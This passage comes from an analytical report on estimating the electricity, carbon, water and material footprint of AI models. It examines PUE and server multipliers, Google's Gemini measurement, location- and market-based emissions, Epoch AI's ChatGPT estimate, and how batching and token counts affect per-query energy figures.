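The central values are 1.50, 1.10 and 1.20, so a facility uses about twice as much electricity as its AI chips do. An assessor who applies only the PUE adds 20%.

### The rest of the server and the spare machines

The host uplift accounts for the rest of the server and equals the server's total power divided by the power of its AI chips. Llopis-Garcia bases the central value of 1.50 on readings from an H100 server that drew 7.92 kW while training a language model. Its eight chips ran at 93% of their rated power, or about 5.2 kW, which gives a ratio of 1.52. The range is 1.43 to 1.88, with the top figure from Google's TPU machines. Chips that answer queries often draw well below their rated power, and the rest of the server then uses a larger share of the total.

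The idle uplift covers machines that a provider keeps switched on for busy hours and breakdowns. It depends on how much of the time the machines have work:

idle uplift = 1 + p × (1 − U) ÷ U

Here U is the share of time that the machines spend serving requests, and p is the power of an idle machine as a fraction of its power at work. No provider discloses p. Llopis-Garcia assumes 0.3. The H100 servers in the section on GPU-hours drew 1.8 kW when idle and up to 7.8 kW in training, which suggests a slightly lower value. Google measured an uplift of 1.10 for its Gemini assistant, from which Llopis-Garcia inferred a U of 75%. If U is 20%, the uplift is 2.2, and the machines use more electricity while idle than while serving requests.

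An assessor has to check what the starting figure already includes. The 4.6 GWh estimated earlier for Llama 4 Scout is based on the power of whole servers, so it already covers the host. If the GPU-hours behind it came from a reserved cluster, they also cover the time the chips stood idle, so an idle uplift would count that time twice. That leaves only the PUE to apply, and at 1.20 it brings the total to 5.5 GWh. Multiplying the chips' 3.5 GWh by the PUE alone would have given 4.2 GWh.

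"Idle power" can also mean the baseline power that a machine draws whether or not it is computing. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a paper from Amazon, puts this at 32% of the energy used to train BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Tools that count only the extra power drawn for a computation would miss it.

The network is the least documented part. The host uplift includes each server's own network connection but not the switches between servers. Google estimates that its data-centre network uses negligible energy per text prompt. Network energy may not be negligible in training, when thousands of servers exchange results throughout the run.

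### Google's measurement of Gemini

In August 2025, Google published the first energy figures for a large AI assistant that were based on readings from the machines running it. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, started by listing every model that helps to answer a Gemini prompt, including the small ones that classify prompts or rank answers. Google tags each model's jobs and knows which machines run them, so the researchers could match power readings to models.

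The readings came from the machines' power supplies, with separate figures for the trays that hold the AI chips and the tray that holds the main processor and memory. Google also recorded how long each machine was allocated to a model and how much of that time it spent idle. The researchers then summed over all machines and hours:

- total energy = Σ machine power × allocated time × PUE
- overhead energy = Σ machine power × allocated time × (PUE − 1)
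- idle energy = Σ idle power × idle time
- active energy = total − overhead − idle

They split the active energy between the chips and the host in proportion to the power each drew, and divided every part by the number of prompts in the same period. They measured for at least a day so that prompts cut off at the start or end of the period would not affect the result.

For comparison, they also calculated a narrow figure like those most benchmarks report. It counts only the active chips, and only in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. The table gives both results in watt-hours for the median text prompt in May 2025.

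| Part | All data centres | Most efficient 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Main processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 (not counted) |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 (not counted) |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 0.01 (not counted) |
| Reported total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Elsworth and colleagues' figure of 0.24 Wh for the "median prompt" to Gemini is one model's average energy per prompt. They calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt in that ranking. They chose a median because a small share of prompts, either very long or sent to little-used models, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up a mean. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts doesn't give Gemini's total consumption, because the median leaves out the effect of those prompts.

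Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Sending more prompts to smaller models may account for part of the factor of 23. If Google moves more than half of its prompts to a small model, the median becomes that model's average, even if the larger models use as much energy per prompt as before.

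The study leaves out users' devices, the network outside Google's data centres, data storage and all training. It also covers only text prompts, not image or video generation.

### Why PUE explains so little of the gap

Google's full figure of 0.24 Wh is 2.4 times its narrow figure of 0.10 Wh, and PUE accounts for little of the difference. Multiplying the narrow figure by the 1.09 PUE of Google's data centres gives 0.11 Wh, and even the industry average of 1.56 would give only 0.16 Wh. Of the 0.14 Wh difference, 0.06 Wh comes from the main processors and memory, 0.04 Wh from the less efficient data centres, and 0.02 Wh each from idle machines and the facility's overhead.

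PUE does not account for most of this because host processors and idle servers count as computing equipment, so their electricity is already in the ratio's denominator. An assessor who multiplies chip energy by PUE therefore treats the chips as the only computing equipment in the building.

Others have proposed multipliers for converting active chip energy to the data centre's total energy use. The first row below comes from Google's measurements. The second is the multiplier suggested to users of AI Energy Score, a public benchmark of chip energy.

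| Source of the multipliers | Host | Idle machines | PUE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini measurement | 1.43 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.71 |
| AI Energy Score | 1.30 | none | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| Llopis-Garcia, central | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.98 |
| Llopis-Garcia, high case | 1.88 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 3.27 |

The combined multipliers for ordinary conditions differ by less than 30%, a small error compared with those in the earlier steps. None of them corrects for how busy the chips are. Google's chips used 40% more energy per prompt across the whole fleet than in its most efficient data centres. Elsworth and colleagues also note that two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, made with different measurement boundaries and test conditions, differed by a factor of six.

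### What critics said, and what providers have published since

In *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, an article for The Verge, Calma reported objections from two researchers whose earlier estimates Google had cited. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, founder of Digiconomist, said Google had left out the water that power plants use. They also wanted Google to report emissions based on the local grid, whereas it had counted its purchases of clean energy. Ren faulted the study for comparing a median with other researchers' averages and for not giving the number of tokens in the median prompt.

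The missing token count is the most serious of these problems for assessors. Without it, they can't convert 0.24 Wh per prompt into energy per token, and so can't apply the figure to longer prompts or other models.

Google contrasted its figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt with an estimate of 10 to 50 millilitres that Ren had co-written. Ren's estimate includes water used at power plants and Google's does not, but this seems to explain only part of the gap. If that water makes up most of a data centre's consumption, as Calma writes, including it would more than double Google's figure, but reaching even 10 millilitres would take a 38-fold increase. The rest of the gap probably comes from energy use, since Ren's estimate was for an older model, GPT-3. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, took issue with Ren's charge that Google was hiding critical information,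 which implies a deliberate choice. Elsworth and colleagues do print their water formula, so a reader can see that it covers only the data centre.

Google has not replaced the figure. On its sustainability website in 2026, Google calls it a point-in-time analysis, warns that it will change with models and user behaviour, and says that nobody has independently verified it. Other providers have published even less usable data for assessors. Mistral gives emissions and water for a 400-token answer, and OpenAI's chief executive has given an average per query without saying what it includes. According to Llopis-Garcia, no major provider publishes energy per token. As of October 2026, Google's emissions tool for cloud customers listed the Gemini API as a separate product but gave no figures for individual models.

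### How PUE can improve while electricity use rises

Google's PUE is among the lowest in the industry. Llopis-Garcia lists 1.14 for Amazon and 1.17 for Microsoft, and traces the 1.56 average to a 2024 survey in which 526 operators reported on their largest data centre. An assessor who doesn't know the site has to choose between such figures, and their labels can mislead. The CLEER dashboard from Sustainable AI Group uses 1.45 by default and labels it a US average. Llopis-Garcia says that 1.45 is not a US average and uses it only as a high value, taken from the top of a range projected by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

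A low PUE means only that little electricity goes to overhead. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that Google's data centres use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average. For the same computing, this cuts total electricity use by about 29%, because computing equipment uses most of the electricity in either case.

Total use can therefore grow quickly even at a low PUE. Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, after 27% the year before, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). The company used about 44 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the increase was roughly 12 terawatt-hours. At a PUE of 1.09, all the overhead in its data centres came to less than 4 terawatt-hours. Even if Google had eliminated cooling and conversion losses, it would have used more electricity than in 2024.

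PUE can get worse when a data centre saves energy. Suppose its computers use 1,000 kWh and its overhead is 200 kWh, giving a PUE of 1.20. The operator then switches off idle servers that use 100 kWh, which also cuts the energy used for cooling by 10 kWh. The site now uses 1,090 kWh instead of 1,200, but its PUE has risen to 1.21.

### From electricity to emissions

Converting facility energy into emissions requires a carbon intensity, which a company can calculate in two ways. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the data centre is located. The market-based method credits the company for clean electricity it has contracted to buy, regardless of where that power physically flows.

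The choice between location-based and market-based carbon intensity makes a large difference for Google. In 2024, its location-based intensity was 345 grams of CO2e per kWh and its market-based intensity was 94. At the market-based value, the 0.24 Wh used by the median Gemini prompt causes 0.023 grams of CO2e. Google adds 0.010 grams for making the hardware, which gives the 0.03 grams it reports. At the location-based value, the same electricity causes 0.083 grams, 3.7 times as much.

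Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives both totals for 2025 by region. The figures below are in thousands of tonnes of CO2e, almost all of it from purchased electricity.

| Region | Location-based | Market-based | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11,669 | 784 | 14.9 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1,102 | 135 | 8.2 |
| Latin America | 131 | 14 | 9.4 |
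| Asia Pacific | 2,247 | 1,883 | 1.2 |
| World | 15,149 | 2,815 | 5.4 |

The gap between the two methods has widened as Google has bought more clean power. In 2023, its worldwide location-based emissions were 2.7 times its market-based emissions. Asia Pacific accounts for 15% of Google's location-based emissions but two-thirds of its market-based emissions, because the company has few clean power contracts there. Outside Europe, two customers may also count the same clean electricity, because no published grid averages there exclude power that other companies have already claimed.

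Alphabet also says it buys renewable electricity equal to 100% of its consumption. That figure compares purchases and use worldwide over a year, so a surplus of solar power in one place and season can offset a shortage in another. Google's stricter measure, its share of carbon-free energy, compares supply and use on each grid, hour by hour. In Asia Pacific it was only 13% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), which attributes the low share to the scarcity of land for wind and solar farms in places such as Singapore and Taiwan.

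Where a single job runs usually affects its emissions more than when it runs. Llopis-Garcia cites measurements in which moving a training job to another region changed its emissions by up to 3.7 times, while starting it at another hour changed them by no more than 8%. To use hourly data, the assessor multiplies the energy used in each hour by the grid's carbon intensity in that hour and adds up the results. For a weeks-long run at steady power, the total should be close to the one obtained using the average intensity for those weeks. Hourly data are more useful for short jobs that an operator can schedule for the cleanest hours.

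Each row applies a published intensity to the 5.5 GWh estimated above for Llama 4 Scout, showing how much the intensity matters.

| Intensity used | kg CO2e per kWh | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec's grid | 0.0265 | 146 |
| Google's 2024 average, market-based | 0.094 | 517 |
| Google's 2024 average, location-based | 0.345 | 1,900 |
| US average | 0.393 | 2,160 |
| World average | 0.483 | 2,660 |
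| Gas plant on site (CLEER's default) | 0.640 | 3,520 |

The highest result is 24 times the lowest. The two Google rows describe the same data centres in the same year, so they differ only in the accounting. Meta's own figure, 1,354 tonnes, is lower than the US average row mainly because it leaves out the rest of the server.

Smaller choices also change the result. The US figure in the table includes emissions from producing and transporting fuel, while the official US average for 2023, 0.350, counts only emissions from the power plant itself. The year also matters on grids that are changing quickly. Llopis-Garcia notes that the 2024 intensity was 24% lower than in 2023 in France but only 2% lower worldwide.

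### From electricity to water

A data centre's water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water it uses on site per kWh of energy used by its computing equipment. Elsworth and colleagues multiply Google's WUE of 1.15 by the energy of the computing equipment, excluding overhead. The median Gemini prompt uses 0.22 Wh on that basis, which gives about 0.25 millilitres of water (the paper gives 0.26, presumably from unrounded figures). At the same rate, the servers that trained Llama 4 Scout would have needed about 5.3 million litres.

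This WUE counts only water that evaporates. Google estimates that it consumes 80% of the water it withdraws, so withdrawal would be a quarter higher than consumption. Providers often publish one of the two quantities without saying which. An assessor who adds withdrawal from one source to consumption from another gets a meaningless total.

To include the water used by power plants, the assessor multiplies facility energy by the water intensity of the electricity. Hydropower is the hardest case, because reservoirs lose a great deal of water to evaporation but also serve other purposes, such as irrigation. If the assessor attributes that evaporation to the electricity, it dominates the result. Llopis-Garcia therefore recommends reporting the total with and without it. A training run in Quebec, where hydropower supplies 94% of the electricity, would have the lowest emissions in the table above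 but could have one of the highest water footprints.

### Estimating the hardware that a job wears out

Embodied emissions can also be estimated from GPU-hours. Llopis-Garcia puts the manufacture and transport of an eight-chip H100-class server at 3,972 kg of CO2e, based mainly on product footprints published by the server maker Dell. If the server lasts five years and works 75% of the time, this is 15 grams per GPU-hour. Llama 4 Scout's share would be about 76 tonnes, which equals 4% of its electricity emissions at the US average carbon intensity, but half of them at Quebec's.

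Alphabet's purchases of equipment and buildings in 2025 caused 9.0 million tonnes of emissions, more than its electricity use did by the market-based method (2.8 million) but less than by the location-based method (15.1 million). Alphabet counts these purchases in full in the year it makes them, which inflates their share of emissions while it is expanding. Axios reports that AI hardware drove most of the 18% rise in Google's emissions in 2025.

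Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, combine the two kinds of emissions in one ratio, compute carbon intensity, which divides the emissions over a chip's whole life by the computation it performs. This ratio improved threefold across Google's TPUs from the v4i to the v6e.

Emissions are only one of the effects of making chips, which also takes metals. Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, estimated this use of materials directly from training compute. They took apart an A100, ground up the parts and measured 32 elements in them. The chip with its heatsink and circuit board contained about 1.5 kg of these elements, including 1,374 grams of copper, 46 of iron, 20 of tin, 13 of silicon and 11 of nickel. The calculation then has two steps:

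GPUs worn out = 6 × N × D ÷ (peak FLOP/s × seconds per year × lifespan in years × utilisation)

kilograms of an element = GPUs worn out × kilograms of that element per GPU

An A100 running at its peak speed for a year performs 9.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For GPT-4, Falk and colleagues used an outside estimate of 222 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.73 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The number of A100s worn out depends on the two remaining inputs:

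| Utilisation | 1-year life | 2-year life | 3-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,800 | 4,400 | 2,934 |
| 35% | 5,029 | 2,515 | 1,676 |
| 50% | 3,520 | 1,760 | 1,174 |

With a five-year life and 60% utilisation, the number of GPUs falls to 587, a fifteenth of the highest estimate. The uncertainty about GPT-4's design is even larger. Falk and colleagues' scenarios range from 17 billion to 440 billion active parameters, which changes the compute, and so the number of GPUs, 26-fold.

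The paper's best-known result is that training GPT-4 required up to 7 tonnes of toxic elements. That figure is for the 5,029 GPUs in the table, and the 8,800 in the worst case would contain about 12 tonnes. Copper makes up almost 99% of the toxic weight, and nearly all the copper is in the heatsink. Copper mining causes pollution, but the total weight mostly reflects the size of the heatsink and is a poor guide to the small amounts of lead, arsenic or cadmium.

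Falk and colleagues model the training as if one GPU worked until it failed and another then took over, but OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. If each GPU lasts two years, that wears out the equivalent of 3,100 to 3,400 GPUs, somewhat more than the formula's 2,515 at 35% utilisation. An assessor who has the GPU-hours can divide them by the working hours in a chip's life without knowing the utilisation.

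The lifespan is harder to estimate. Falk and colleagues chose one to three years, citing a study of 18,688 GPUs in which failures that needed intervention clustered around 2.8 years. But failed GPUs aren't always scrapped, and companies plan for longer lifespans, with Amazon assuming five years for some of its servers and Alphabet generally assuming six. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, uses four.

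These assumptions differ less than they appear to, because Falk and colleagues assume the chips run constantly. A three-year life therefore gives three years of work, compared with 2.4 years in the Moshi study (four years at 60% use) and 3.75 in Llopis-Garcia's (five years at 75%). Only the one-year life is far from the rest, and all of the paper's highest figures depend on it.

The same method gives tiny results for small models. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on open Portuguese language models, applied it to ten training runs, assuming 60% utilisation and a three-year life. Together the runs used up 0.307 kg of copper, less than a quarter of the copper in one A100.

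All these figures are lower bounds, because Falk and colleagues counted only the GPU and only the material in the finished product. The rest of the server, the network and cooling equipment, and the waste from mining and manufacturing would add to them. The effects of mining differ so much between metals that weight is a poor measure of harm. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* instead uses an index of how far each metal's use depletes the world's supply. Where it has to derive GPU-hours from FLOPs, it assumes chips run at 27% of their peak speed.

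An estimate that counts only carbon can favour the wrong hardware. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026), a study of six years of changes in how researchers train models on their own machines, notes that a newer GPU may cut emissions while increasing water use or the depletion of metals.

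## Estimating a closed model's energy per query from parameter and token counts

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's chip-hours, parameter count or batch size, so an assessor estimating the energy of a single query can count only the tokens that go into the model and come out of it. Assessors usually guess the number of active parameters, multiply it by the number of tokens in a typical answer, and work out how long a chip would need to do that computation. Published estimates for a chatbot query range from about 0.3 to 7 watt-hours.

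### Epoch AI's estimate for ChatGPT

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (February 2025) shows every step of such an estimate for GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT.

1. Active parameters: Epoch AI had earlier put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters, with 100 to 400 billion plausible. To err on the high side, it took 400 billion and assumed that the model uses a quarter of them for each token, which gives 100 billion.
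2. Operations: 500 output tokens × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ FLOPs.
3. Chip time: an H100 at its FP16 peak needs 0.1 seconds for that many operations. At an assumed utilisation of 10%, it needs one second.
4. Energy: with its share of the server and the building, an H100 can draw up to 1,500 watts. At an assumed average of 70%, that is 1,050 watts, so one second takes 1,050 watt-seconds, or about 0.3 Wh.

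Epoch AI checked the 10% utilisation figure against market prices. Many companies sell access to Llama 3.1 405B, so competition should keep the price close to cost. Generating a million tokens with it takes 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. An H100 rented for $2 an hour would do that for 22 cents at its FP8 peak, but the average price was $3.50, about 16 times as much. If chip rental were the only cost, utilisation would be 6% of the FP8 peak, or 13% of the FP16 peak that the energy estimate uses. If the price also covered profit or other costs, utilisation would be higher.

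The parameter guess is harder to check. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from how much well-known text they have memorised, and gives GPT-4o a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, which fits Epoch AI's range. But the method is coarse, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 get the same bound. The formula also needs the number of active parameters, which a minimum size doesn't determine.

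The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at Epoch AI's values, which give 0.29 Wh before rounding.

| Assumption | Value used | Lower alternative | Higher alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion: 0.15 Wh | 200 billion: 0.59 Wh |
| Output tokens | 500 | 265: 0.16 Wh | 1,400: 0.83 Wh |
| Utilisation | 10% | 20%: 0.15 Wh | 5%: 0.59 Wh |
| Average power per chip | 1,050 W | 600 W: 0.17 Wh | 1,350 W: 0.38 Wh |
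| All four together | 0.29 Wh | 0.02 Wh | 4.2 Wh |

All of the alternatives are plausible. Epoch AI's central guess is that GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters. The active count would be 50 billion if a quarter of them are active and 200 billion if all are. Answers in a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged about 265 tokens. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which write out intermediate steps before answering, averaged nearly 1,400 tokens in an informal test with five questions. Epoch AI thought other reasonable assumptions could lower the result to about 0.1 Wh or raise it to 4 Wh.

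The formula also leaves out the prompt. This hardly matters for a typed question, but Epoch AI estimates that a query uses about 2.5 Wh with 10,000 input tokens, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh with 100,000. Energy use rises faster than prompt length because of the attention step. A follow-up question about the same document uses much less energy, since the model can reuse the stored context.

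An assessor can't get these figures by adding input tokens to output tokens and applying the same 10% utilisation to both. For 10,000 extra input tokens, that method would add 5.9 Wh, more than double Epoch AI's estimate, presumably because a chip runs much closer to its peak speed when processing a prompt than when generating an answer.

### Why published figures differ more than tenfold

Epoch AI wrote its article to correct the figure of 3 Wh per query. Alex de Vries of Digiconomist had estimated 2.9 Wh in 2023. GenAI Impact, the non-profit that maintains the EcoLogits calculator, gives 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a chatbot exchange, with a midpoint of 4.39 Wh. Other figures are lower. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stated 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query in June 2025. In a Microsoft study, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka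 and colleagues (2025) estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for large models. Google measured 0.24 Wh for Gemini.

The main cause of the gap is batching. Take a server with eight H100s that runs Epoch AI's assumed model in FP8. For each token the chips have to read 100 billion bytes of parameters, and together they can read 26.8 trillion bytes per second, so a single user gets at most 268 tokens per second. A 500-token answer takes 1.9 seconds. If the server draws 7.1 kW, 70% of its rating, the answer costs 3.7 Wh. More users can share the same reads:

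| Users served at once | Energy per 500-token answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 Wh |
| 8 | 0.46 Wh |
| 15 | 0.25 Wh |
| 64 | 0.06 Wh |

Changing the batch size alone produces nearly the whole range of published figures. Real servers read memory below its rated speed, which raises all four values, and a server with a single user draws less power, which lowers the first. Epoch AI's assumed 10% utilisation corresponds to about 15 users on this server, so it is effectively a guess about batch size, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

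Measurements on one open model show an effect of about this size. AI Energy Score, which sends requests one at a time, measured 1.72 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B in FP16. A 2025 study by Caravaca and colleagues measured 0.08 Wh, about a twentieth as much, for the same model and format with batching. A test of the open model BLOOM led by Sasha Luccioni, also without batching, measured about 4 Wh per query. That system handled 558 requests an hour, and its chips drew only about a quarter of their rated power.

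Ignoring batching does not explain every high estimate, though. According to Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026), de Vries started from an estimate that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers with A100 chips. At full power these would use 564 MWh a day, or 2.9 Wh for each of 195 million daily requests. The inputs to this figure suggest that it does account for batching, although Oviedo and colleagues list it among those that do not. The underlying estimate assumed 2,000 output tokens per request, so each server had to generate about 1,250 tokens per second. Eight A100s can read the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model in FP16 at most 47 times per second, so each server would have had to serve at least 27 users at once to keep up.

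De Vries's figure is higher than Epoch AI's mostly because de Vries assumed answers four times as long. The remaining 2.5-fold difference per output token comes from an older chip, a larger model and the assumption of full power.

EcoLogits instead extrapolates from open models that its developers can measure, in which they say energy per token rises linearly with the number of parameters, as quoted in RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*. For closed models, they estimate the parameter count from leaks and probable development cost, and report a minimum and a maximum. The result therefore depends on guessing the model's size and assuming that its provider runs it like the measured ones. EcoLogits now assumes a batch of 64, according to *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a paper on the energy use of coding agents. If the 1.83 to 6.95 Wh estimate used the same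 setting, the parameter guess or the length of the answer probably explains more of the gap than batching does.

OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh per query would settle much of this if the company explained it. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports experts' objection that Altman never defined an "average" query, and Luccioni's view that a rigorous answer would be a range. It isn't clear whether OpenAI measured or estimated the figure. On its teaching site, OpenAI relies on Epoch AI's outside estimate of 0.3 Wh.

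The lower figures also differ more than they appear to. Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh is for 500 output tokens, while the Microsoft median of 0.31 Wh is for a typical answer of 300 tokens, so the Microsoft estimate is about 1.7 times as high per token.

### Starting from a server's speed

Oviedo and colleagues avoided both the parameter count and the utilisation rate by starting from the measured speed of whole servers:

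energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)

The 3.6 converts kilowatt-seconds to watt-hours. The tokens per second are the server's total for all users, so the formula already accounts for batching. Nvidia publishes such speeds for open models on servers with eight H100s. If a server draws 7.1 kW in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 and generates 2,300 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes 0.31 Wh.

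Since the true values for a closed model are unknown, Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of values. Server power mostly fell between 40% and 90% of the rating, PUE between 1.05 and 1.40, and half the answers had between 129 and 618 tokens. They pooled the results for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, which they considered similar in size to the most used closed models. Half of the simulated queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. When they simulated longer answers typical of reasoning models, with a median of 5,000 tokens, the median energy per query rose to 3.91 Wh.

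They then compared their estimates with figures from other studies, converted to H100 chips and FP8. All values are in watt-hours per query.

| Model | Published, without batching | Measured with batching | Oviedo and colleagues' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 | 0.04 and 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 | none for short answers | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | none | 0.21 in two studies | 0.39 |

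The first column contains one measurement, from AI Energy Score, and two estimates by the International Energy Agency. They are 4 to 21 times as high as the medians in the last column. The paper's headline claim that tests under unrealistic conditions overestimate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20 comes from this comparison.

The estimates are within about a factor of two of the batched measurements, some higher and some lower. Most of the measurements cover only the chips, while the estimates include the server and the building, so the estimates should be somewhat higher. Mixtral's is lower, which suggests that it is too low. The conversion to FP8 also assumes a larger saving than Yang and Armour measured. Oviedo and colleagues divide FP16 figures by 1.7, a saving of 41%, while Yang and Armour found a quarter. With the smaller saving, AI Energy Score's figure becomes about 1.3 Wh, which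 slightly widens the gap.

All the authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI services and has an interest in low figures. I see no sign that this distorted the inputs, which come from public benchmarks. I am more concerned that the benchmarks describe servers with a constant queue of requests. If a provider keeps many half-empty servers running so that users get fast answers, the unbatched tests are less wrong than the factor of 4 to 20 implies. Oviedo and colleagues also held the server's speed constant beyond 4,000 tokens, and they acknowledge this probably makes their estimate for long answers too low.

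### Testing both proxies on open models

Assessors can't test parameter and token counts as proxies on closed models, but Yang and Armour's measurements of open models show how well the two predict energy use when the counts are exact. They measured 86 model versions from 11 families, with 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters. Half were mixture-of-experts models. Many can run with or without a reasoning stage, and counting each mode separately gave 134 configurations.

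Yang and Armour's six hardware platforms ranged from a desktop graphics card to a server with eight H100s. The models answered questions from seven benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and other fields, and the researchers kept a queue of requests so that the chips were always full. They recorded only the chips' power, and discarded the first 10% and the last 15% of each run, when the chips were filling up or emptying.

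Energy per answer had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.79 with generated tokens, well above the 0.28 to 0.52 reported earlier for active parameters. The token count is therefore the better choice for an assessor who can use only one proxy, and customers can usually see it.

Ranking configurations by token count still puts 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with half for random guessing. Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated almost the same number of tokens on the same desktop card, but one used 23 times as much energy. Parameter counts would have ranked these two correctly. Judging by their names, however, they differ only about sixfold in size, so multiplying tokens by parameters would still have underestimated the energy ratio by a factor of almost four.

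Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the number of tokens varied by a factor of 6 to 14 and the energy per token by a factor of 3 to 10, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Much of the token count's success as a proxy for energy use came from the difference between reasoning and ordinary modes. Switching on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average, mostly because the output was longer. Among configurations in the same mode, energy per token mattered about as much as the number of tokens.

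Parameter-based formulas can't capture this second part. For example, the simplified estimator in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* predicts the same energy per token for any two models with the same number of parameters.

Energy per token also rises within a single answer. In long runs with four reasoning models, Yang and Armour found that the last tokens used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first. As an answer grows, its stored context takes up more of the chip's memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch. The number of requests running at once fell to 19–37% of its initial value, but the chips still drew 78–94% of their initial power. An estimate based on a fixed energy per token will therefore be too low for long answers.

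The choice of proxy can also change which models look efficient. Yang and Armour listed the models that no other model beat on both benchmark score and energy, then made the same lists with tokens in place of energy. Only 10 of the 25 models on the energy lists were also on the token lists.

These results are a best case for the two proxies because Yang and Armour knew the parameter counts, ran every model under the same load and measured only the chips' energy use. For closed models, the assessor has to guess the parameter count, and each provider runs its models in its own way.

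#### Which tokens to count

Counting output tokens is reasonable for chatbots, because most of their energy goes into output. It is less reasonable for coding agents, which call a model many times per task and resend much of the same text with each call. Providers cache the results of processing that text, which saves most of the arithmetic but not all of the energy.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* compares EcoLogits with an estimator that counts these repeated inputs, using records of the tokens agents actually processed. In the central case, the second estimate was about 25 times as high. Batching and differences in PUE explain little of the gap. Raising the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the higher estimate by only 2.4%, and giving both estimators a PUE of 1.2 still left a ratio of 23.

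EcoLogits gives one of the highest published figures for a chat query but may thus give one of the lowest for an agent. Neither estimate has been checked against metered energy use, and both depend on stand-ins. The paper treated Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 as Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 because EcoLogits did not list the newer models.

### Matching closed models to measured open ones

CLEER, the method behind Sustainable AI Group's dashboard, estimates a closed model's energy use by comparing it with open models instead of guessing its parameter count. Sustainable AI Group measured the energy use and speed of more than 20 open models, with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, on known hardware, varying the batch size, the chips and how the chips shared the work. CLEER then uses the resulting curves for the open models that perform most like the closed model to estimate a range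 for its likely energy per token.

The estimates for a given task vary more than 30-fold between models. Providers' large models, such as Anthropic's Opus, use nearly four times as much energy on average as their small ones, such as Haiku. A typical session with a coding agent uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat. Newer models are not noticeably more efficient than older ones.

Sustainable AI Group also compared its estimates with the models' prices. In about one in five pairs, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use. Price is a convenient proxy because every customer has the bill. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, calculated that a server with eight Nvidia GB300 chips running the open model Kimi K3 draws about 12.7 kW before cooling. To cover the other models on which he had spent nearly $6,000 in six months, he assumed that impact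 rises in proportion to cost. Judging by the CLEER comparison, price is about as reliable as token counts for ranking models, though that comparison uses estimated rather than measured energy.

CLEER assumes that two models that perform alike also use similar amounts of energy. But a provider can give up speed to put more users in a batch, which cuts the energy per token. A closed model that answers slowly may therefore be a large model, which raises energy use, or a small one in a very full batch, which lowers it. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) predicts computing time for closed models from the outside, but it has to use the power draw of local machines to convert that time into energy.

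The Sustainable AI Group dashboard gives every model the same number of tokens, so that differences reflect energy per token. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out a large part of the real differences in energy use. In Yang and Armour's tests, models given the same questions differed by a factor of 6 or more in the number of tokens they generated, so a model with a low CLEER score that gives long answers could use more energy in practice than a model with a high score that gives short ones.

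The best check would be a provider's own measurement for one named model. Boris Gamazaychikov, who heads Sustainable AI Group, told Heatmap News that he hoped providers who disagreed would publish data to prove him wrong. The group says it would replace its estimates with trustworthy measurements wherever they appear.

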